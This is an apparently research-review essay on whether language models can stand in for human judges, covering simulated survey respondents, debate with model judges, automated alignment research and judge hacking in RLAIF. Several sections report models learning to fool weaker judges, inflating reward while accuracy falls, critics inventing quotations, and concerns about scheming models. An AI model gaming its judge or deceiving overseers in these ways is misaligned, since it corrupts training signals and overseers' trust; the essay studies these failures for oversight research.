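A model whose predictions correlate highly with real results ranks treatments well, but it may still get the size of their effects wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. The published version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and reports that GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who reviewed the results, puts the predictions at about twice the real size. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that correlations were low for experiments outside surveys and for differences between demographic groups.

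Models also predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Given a choice between a certain $5 and an even chance of $12, many people take the $5, although the gamble pays $6 on average. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this type. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that paid more on average, but 0.48 with people's real choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were.

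People also expect others to be more rational than they really are. When GPT-4o inferred a person's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those that people draw. An overseer who finds a simulated answer convincingly human is therefore a poor check on the simulation, because the overseer also expects too much rationality.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.85, because ranking the effects of messages is a different task from predicting how people choose between gambles. The gamble results are more worrying for HCH, because a simulation that replaces Hugh's caution with a calculation of average outcomes would give someone else's verdict.

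### How well do models predict one person?

A model can often match a person's answers without knowing anything about that person, by always giving the most common answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how much better a model can do than this. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them complete surveys and experiments. Participants took the same tests again two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each participant. The table shows how often each method matched people's answers to 150 questions about subjects such as politics, religion and family.

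| Source of the answer | Matches |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model told the person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given the same and trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, education and party made predictions about one point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The interview and surveys together closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. They did not improve predictions in games played for real money, where the simulated people still acted more rationally than the real ones. Binz and colleagues also found that adding personal details, such as age, nationality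 and diagnoses, made almost no difference to predictions of individual behaviour in experiments.

How well a model seems to predict a person's answers depends on the measure used. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) distinguishes two correlations between people and their simulated twins. The first compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. A twin that always gave the average answer could do well on this measure, because some statements are popular with nearly everyone. The second compares answers to a single question across many people, which tests whether someone who agrees more than other people has a twin that agrees more than other twins. This second correlation was only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence, though detailed personal information improved it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about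 personality tests, on which models with low average error mostly stayed close to what people in general would answer.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites similar accuracy for another large collection of twins, based on 2,058 Americans. The twins matched about 72% of the participants' answers, which is 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own answers when asked again. So models can partly predict an individual's answers, at least about attitudes that come up in a long interview. But Hugh's verdict on an unfamiliar program also depends on which lines he would notice and which questions he would think to ask, and an interview about his life reveals little about either.

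### What would people conclude after thinking it over?

Nobody can observe what Hugh would conclude after an ideal process of reflection. One practical approximation is the deliberative poll, developed at Stanford by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey participants, let them study and discuss an issue, and survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to reveal what a small but representative public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue more deeply.

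In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) repeated the poll with six recent models. For each model they created 498 simulated citizens from the records of real people in the first survey. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

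| Stage | Real panel | Lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After the discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel ended with a majority for resuming, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have been wrong by only 2.2 points. The models contained information about the real poll's result, but hiding the name of the plant brought none of them more than two points closer to the real panel. The simulated discussion also had little effect. When Jang and colleagues had the same agents speak without seeing one another's contributions, the final shares were within nine points of those after a discussion.

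In another test, the researchers gave each agent an argument against its position and varied who had supposedly made it. When they attributed the argument to the agent's own earlier turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. In five of the six models, agents switched least often when the researchers attributed it to a fellow participant. This could matter for a tree in which a model consults copies of itself, because the model may accept the copies' mistakes too readily if it takes their replies for its own earlier thoughts.

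The comparison with the poll puts the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The researchers gave each simulated citizen only five personal details and mostly withheld the citizen's opinion, and three short rounds are a poor substitute for a three-day event with experts and moderators. A poll also measures the views of a group, so a model could fail to reproduce it and still predict what one well-documented person would think after reflection.

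Even then, matching what someone thinks now would be weak evidence that a model can predict what they would think later. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate messages. When three small models predicted people's answers, their errors were only 7% larger than those of simple statistical methods, but their errors about how much the messages changed those answers were more than twice as large. When the researchers chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers, estimates of the changes became worse in eight of nine cases. Considered prediction is a prediction of change, so it needs tests in which people think for longer and researchers compare their new answers with the model's forecast.

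### Do model judges respond to debate as people do?

Oversight researchers often test debate with model judges, which are much cheaper than people. The results apply to people only if debate changes a model's verdicts roughly as it changes a person's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference in 2026, compares 507 judgements by people with more than 75,000 by models.

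The researchers chose ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges picked a statement before and after the debate. About half the people began with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably pick the wrong statement about how the United States regulated them.

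| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

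Combining people's verdicts increased the benefit of the debate. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with one another added no further benefit. Confidence was also informative, since people who were at least 75% confident after reading the debate were right 74% of the time.

Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of model judges. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was about three points, and seven copies did not do significantly better. Making the copies reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these panels, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models. These judges also had different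 personas, so the study does not show which kind of diversity helped. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels.

People and models are hard to compare here because they started at such different accuracies. People began below the 50% they would get by guessing, while all the models in the table began above 70%, probably because they had learned the facts in training. A judge who starts at 93% can gain at most seven percentage points and has far more right answers that a debate could change than wrong ones it could correct.

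For a closer comparison, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered the five large models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. GPT-4o then gained seven points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, both significant, while the other three changed by less than two points. Debate did help some model judges, so the paper's title is too sweeping. But a belief that a model holds on instruction may not behave like a real one. The researchers told the judge both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

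Without assigned beliefs, the large models judged much more accurately than these people. They were right at least 78.9% of the time after a debate, compared with 57.6% for people. But as proxies for people, they would have misled the researchers. The gain from debate for people was 16 points, while a team that had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that debate does harm, and one that had tested only GPT-5.2 would have expected a small gain. The result for people is itself uncertain, because each condition had roughly 100 participants and no outside expert had checked the statements.

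Researchers who want to know whether a protocol helps people therefore have to include some people. Stanford University describes a method by the sociologist David Broska that combines a small human study with a large simulated one. In its simplest form, the estimate of how much people gain from debate is

$$\hat{g} = \bar{m}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{shared}} - \bar{m}_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

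where $\bar{m}_{\text{all}}$ is the average gain of the model judges over all the debates, and the bracket is the difference between people's gain and the models' gain on the debates that both have judged. Suppose model judges gain 4 points over 5,000 debates. On the 200 debates that people also judged, the models gain 3 points and people gain 15. The estimate for people is then 4 + 12 = 16 points. The model judges make the estimate more precise only if they tend to gain on the same debates as people do. If the two are unrelated, the simulated judgements just add noise.

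None of this is necessary when the finished system will use a model as the judge, as in training where the reward comes from a model's verdicts. A test with the same model then uses the judge that the finished system will use.

### Handing over research judgement

The most consequential judgement developers may delegate is whether their next AI system is safe. Some plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, with each generation of agents helping to assess the next. In May 2026, researchers at AISI argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this approach could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

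Their argument starts from the need to establish the probability that the next model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden aim. Because developers cannot release the model where it could do serious harm just to see what it does, they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far a result on a substitute applies to the real model. People are systematically bad at such judgements, so an agent that learns from their approval will make the mistakes they tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

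An assessment can also fail even when every piece of research in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each find that the new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability is about 10%. The AISI researchers expect such hidden connections to be more common in AI research than in human research, because the agents share weights and training data and produce more papers than anyone can trace.

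Human scientists make both kinds of error, and other sciences recover from them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he writes that "we have a real shot" at it. He has in mind agents that match the best human researchers, because their work is much easier to evaluate than a superhuman system's. He also separates kinds of research by how people can check them. In much alignment research, as in biology or physics, researchers can run an experiment, interpret it and test the interpretation with another. People have a good record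 of evaluating such work, and companies that want to automate other sciences have commercial reasons to get better at it. People have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research, such as building an overall argument that a system is safe, where no experiment can settle the matter.

Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the experimental work first. Large numbers of capable agents could then test oversight methods, study models' internal workings and look for signs of scheming, and what they learn would make it safer to automate the conceptual work. He does not treat success as likely by default. He worries about scheming, and also that developers will lack the examples, the time or the will to automate the research properly.

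The two sides disagree mainly about how much unchecked judgement the experimental work contains. AISI's researchers point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour involves deciding which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read the results. Carlsmith agrees that the final safety case is partly conceptual, but he doubts that agents at the level of human experts will require major conceptual advances. The AISI paper proposes ways to test some of this, such as giving agents research problems that people have already solved but whose solutions appeared after the agents' training, and giving non-experts problems that only experts can judge. Good results would support Carlsmith's view of the individual steps, but they would be weaker evidence about the final assessment, because no finished project provides a known answer to whether a more capable model is scheming.

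Carlsmith also considers using a model to predict what one particular person would do. Developers could train it to imitate a trusted researcher, whom he calls Bob, so closely that they would trust it to act as Bob would even on questions where nobody can check the answer. He says it is a very open question whether this would work. The studies of simulated people suggest that the model would have to learn from a great deal of Bob's actual work, not just a description of him. A faithful imitation would also have Bob's blind spots, so reviewers who think differently from him would still need to check its work.

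## What happens when a weaker model judge trains a stronger model?

A model judge that is right 95% of the time is good enough for many experiments. If its verdicts become the reward in training, as in RLAIF, its errors matter much more, because training reinforces wrong answers that the judge accepts. The model can get better at winning the judge's approval without improving at the task. This problem, called judge hacking, threatens any plan to use an existing model's verdicts to train a more capable successor.

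### Why accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough

Let $a$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. As Zhou (2026) writes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge's overall acceptance rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after training. The judge accepts 95% of right answers throughout. It accepts 10% of the wrong answers the model gives before training and 80% of those it gives afterwards.

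| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 400 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 570 | 380 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 40 | 480 |
| Judge's score for the model | 61% | 86% |
| Judge's verdicts that are correct | 93% | 50% |

The judge's score rises by 25 points while true accuracy falls by 20. The judge has not changed, but training changes the wrong answers it sees. Before training, most were ordinary mistakes, which it usually caught, but a few had some feature that made it accept them almost every time. On a question that the model gets right one time in five, the judge approves an honest attempt only about 27% of the time, so an answer with that feature gets nearly four times as much reward on average. Training makes such answers more common, and they replace honest attempts that would sometimes have been right.

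A flaw in the judge does no harm until the model produces an answer that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore multiply how often a model gives a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. If the model gives one kind in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts 60% of those, a batch of 256 answers will contain about three rewarded examples. If the judge accepts another kind 95% of the time but the model gives it only once in a thousand answers, a rewarded example will appear about once in four batches. A small model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of their main training runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest product in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

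Accuracy on a static test was a poor guide to which judge was safer. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, one 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run, because the more accurate judge was more likely to accept certain bad answers. When the researchers blocked one flaw with a fixed rule, the model exploited a different flaw in all four runs.

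The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at a problem, and when the honest attempts fail, a bad answer that fools the judge may be the only one to earn a reward. The researchers had to add bad answers to the model's earlier training because it rarely gave them otherwise. Their results therefore explain which flaw a model will exploit first, but not how often exploitation would begin in ordinary training.

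### Training on the verdict alone

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The table covers the runs with judges from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and shows how the models did on 200 other problems before training and after 150 steps.

| Size of model and judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
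|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion, 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5 billion, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Training raised the judge's acceptance rate in every case but never raised accuracy. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge's rewards were the reason that model had not improved. The smaller model made no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers. All the judges in the table were at least as large as the models they trained, so a judge can be misled even by a less capable model.

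Different judges often accept the same wrong answers. Zhou had a Qwen model judge its own answers to the same kind of problem and trained it on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different companies still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason at length, it made far fewer mistakes and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller.

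Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the model's. This cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, and the protection lasted when Zhou used these verdicts as the reward. But it works only if the judge can solve the problem. A judge that can't will usually commit to a wrong answer and then reject the right one, so a stronger model would usually get no reward for solving problems that the judge can't.

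### Google DeepMind's experiment

A critic might help such a judge by pointing out mistakes that it would not find alone. Researchers had already trained models to debate, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but there the questions were about a text that the judge could not see, and the debaters argued for assigned answers. In August 2026 Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition-style mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. Each round of training worked as follows:

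1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, the solver, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
4. Training improves the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

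The baseline left out the critic. In a third version, the researchers used an answer key to reward the solver, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect checking. They otherwise used the key only to measure results. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
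|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Held roughly steady |

The researchers describe the critic's effect as recovering 45% of the gap in performance. Perfect checking raised the peak by 4.7 points over the judge alone, and the critic raised it by 2.1:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is small, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

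Accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers use a judge when they have no answer key and can see only the judge's score, not the true accuracy. Without a critic, the score kept rising as accuracy fell, so developers would have had no sign of when to stop training to get the 72.6% model. With a critic, they could have stopped late and lost little accuracy.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer when it had a critic. The researchers tracked the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 if the verdicts are perfect and 0 if they are no better than chance. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solver's reasoning. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained material meant to sway the judge rather than solve the problem.

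These tricks worked on new problems too. The gap between rewards on training problems and new ones was much smaller with a judge than with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weakness can be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular question. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

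The researchers tried two simpler remedies, and both did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline faster. In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak with or without a critic. An instruction is much easier to override than a hidden aim a model has learned, so this is only weak evidence that debate would correct a scheming model.

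Debate training took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and the researchers made smaller updates to keep the two roles stable. The finished system does not need a critic, though. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They therefore allow the critic to argue against every solution, and even to lie, as long as this makes the solver's answers more reliable.

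### An extra round for a weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting the solver reply slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. Adding the reply did not help the normal judge, because a single critique already kept it reliable.

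The debates were often poor. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations, and the solver answered with accusations and emphatic formatting. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it also read a reply. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative sign that further rounds help, but concede that neither side learned to argue as they had hoped.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

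Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and it soon won almost every debate. The solver's accuracy collapsed, probably in part because right and wrong answers earn the same reward when the judge rejects every solution, which leaves the solver nothing to learn from. The researchers prevented this by penalising critiques over a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results.

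A word limit also restricts honest criticism. Explaining a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words, and the judge may miss the error without the full explanation. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, a critic will exploit the judge unless developers somehow restrict the critic. They hope to find restrictions that leave room for a full argument.

They also trained the critic with the answer key, keeping the solver fixed, to see whether the critic could do better. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too random or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. So even a critic that can identify the right verdict may be unable to persuade the judge of it.

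### Studies that found something different

Wells and colleagues (2026) also used a weaker judge to train a solver and a critic on mathematics. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because the solver benefits from being right as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose an unfair critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for right answers and from 30% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. A developer might accept this if they want only a good solver, but not if they also want to rely on the judge's verdicts.

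In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge recognise right and wrong answers, but they did no training. They compared judging with a critic to open consultancy, which has no critic, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain, so the extra computation does not explain it.

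In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, one of those judges had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those from consultancies but only 16% to 31% of those from debates. It had started to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A June version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

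In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with selection, which takes less compute. They generated 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then calculated how accurate the solver would be if it gave the solution the judge scored highest out of several. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way lowered accuracy when the judge had no critic, and adding a critic removed this drop. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made almost no difference, which suggests that developers may not need to train the critic.

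### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. The gap between a judge's score and the truth cannot be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so a solver that is nearly always right has little opportunity to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of its problems, and suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two studies had similar results for the critic, however. DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge until the researchers limited how much it could write, and it kept making weak objections afterwards.

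The training method matters too. Selection can only choose among answers the model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every question. That may be why a fixed critic was enough for Arcadia Alignment but did no better than no critic in DeepMind's preliminary runs. A solver that keeps learning can probably find ways to get past a fixed critic. Elasky and colleagues found that replies after the first critique did not change the judge's accuracy, but they warn that replies might still help during training, which they did not test.

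The effect of the ability gap between judge and model is harder to isolate. Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be worst when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang tried to test this by comparing pairings planned in advance. In one comparison, though, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. How far the hacking went in the end depended more on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations, and only one involved a judge smaller than the model. The results of Elasky and colleagues also suggest that the size of the gap is the wrong thing to measure, since a strong critic is useful only to a judge that can check its critiques.

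A model too weak to give reliable verdicts may still be able to suggest improvements. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model critiques a stronger model's answers, and the researchers train the stronger model to answer as it would after reading the best critiques. The stronger model improved on tests of following instructions and of graduate-level science. The weaker model only had to suggest a useful revision, without judging whether the final answer was right.

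### Use in production

Developers already use model ratings as rewards. Elasky and colleagues report that training for tasks such as creative writing and designing experiments relies substantially on expert labels, model ratings or both, and they cite the technical reports for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The model ratings don't have to involve a critic or a debate.

Bodkin and colleagues claimed in October 2026 that no leading company has documented using scalable oversight protocols in production, but they made the claim in passing, in a paper about how well staff understand AI-written code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from the same month, has headings for model training and for AI control, which covers monitoring and restricting models that may not be trustworthy, but none for debate. This is consistent with the claim but does not confirm it, because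 debate could be part of a training method without having its own heading. The report also provides no evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's researchers present debate training as research and plan to extend it to tasks without clear answers. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to reward the next generation, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens and people cannot judge such long attempts quickly enough. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but they would no longer judge the answers used in training.

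## Can a judge with little time or compute check a model that has far more?

Checking work can take much less effort than producing it. A sudoku that took an hour to solve takes a minute to check. If the same holds for the work of AI models, a slow judge could keep up with a fast model without reading the millions of tokens the model generated to reach an answer.

The clearest examples come from mathematics. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that you can walk between any two corners of a flat-sided shape, in any number of dimensions, along a number of edges that never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that an open online collaboration tried and failed to settle the question in 2010. Huiberts,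 in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. Nobody could have checked it by measuring the shapes, since the smallest one in the proof has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Someone looking for a proof may try thousands of ideas that fail, but the checker only has to go through the one that worked. The check works even if the proof's author is dishonest. Formal proofs used to take a lot of work to write. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced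 a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

People still have to check that the computer proved the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a line of code that looks like this theorem but states something false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. OpenAI published about 290 papers with Lean code in October, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

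Most oversight questions cannot be stated formally. Lean could check a proof that the payroll program never pays the same hour of overtime twice, once someone had thought to ask and had defined overtime exactly. But "safe to use" has no formal definition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract, where only human judgement can determine whether each passage is right.

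Theorists represent this judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The classic methods of checking a single powerful model fail when a computation includes an oracle, but debate, which uses a second model, still works for every problem in PSPACE.

### Pointing to one wrong step

The judge has the least to read in a form of debate called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single mistake in it. In OpenAI's debates between people, the same term meant questioning an earlier copy of the opponent.

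In February 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time* introduced a measure of the judge's work called debate query complexity (DQC). DQC is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, across the question and the debate, to be certain of the right answer. The computation is represented as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice argues that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob argues that it outputs 1.

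1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of one gate where he says Alice went wrong, or accepts her work.
3. The judge reads that number, the output Alice wrote for the gate and the gate's two inputs. If the output does not follow from the inputs, Bob wins.

If the true output is 1, Alice cannot get from the question to 0 without an error at some gate, and Bob can point to it. If she writes 1 as the final output, he can point to that instead. If the true output is 0, she can fill in every gate correctly and leave him nothing to point to. The judge therefore never has to read more than

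$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3$$

bits. For a circuit with $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, Bob's number takes 20 bits. Alice's output and the two inputs add three more, so the judge reads 23 bits. A circuit with about a trillion gates ($2^{40}$) takes 43. The debaters do the rest of the work, because Alice has to compute every value and Bob has to go through them.

The paper's main theorem describes exactly which problems a judge can settle this cheaply:

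$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the question, and "/poly" means that the judge has notes of polynomial length, which can depend on how long the question is but not on what it asks. The proof that logarithmic reading is enough applies cross-examination to the judge. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate that a judge can decide in polynomial time. Alice can write out the judge's own calculation, and Bob can point to an error in it. In the other direction, a judge who reads at most $a\log_2 n$ bits has fewer than $n^a$ places to look, across all possible values of those bits. The debaters can leave out everything else, and the rules for what to read next fit in the notes.

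Reading bits at random wouldn't help the judge much. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, even a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time has to read at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exchange about a large software change. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, which calls a library. The coder quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use works differently. The judge only has to look up which version is in use.

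The February theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Since Bob chooses which step the judge sees, he can pick one the judge will get wrong. If the judge would misjudge one step in 10,000, an argument with a million steps gives Bob about 100 correct steps he can object to and win. This is unlikely with logic gates, since anyone can look up what AND should give, but it is a danger when each step is a small human judgement. Counting bits also leaves out the work of understanding a step, which may be most of the work when the step is a line of a contract.

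### Flaws that neither side can find

The reviewer in the software example knew where the error was, but in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described debates in which the honest side knows that an argument is wrong and can't find the mistake. Neither debater can find the flaw in such an obfuscated argument with a feasible amount of computation.

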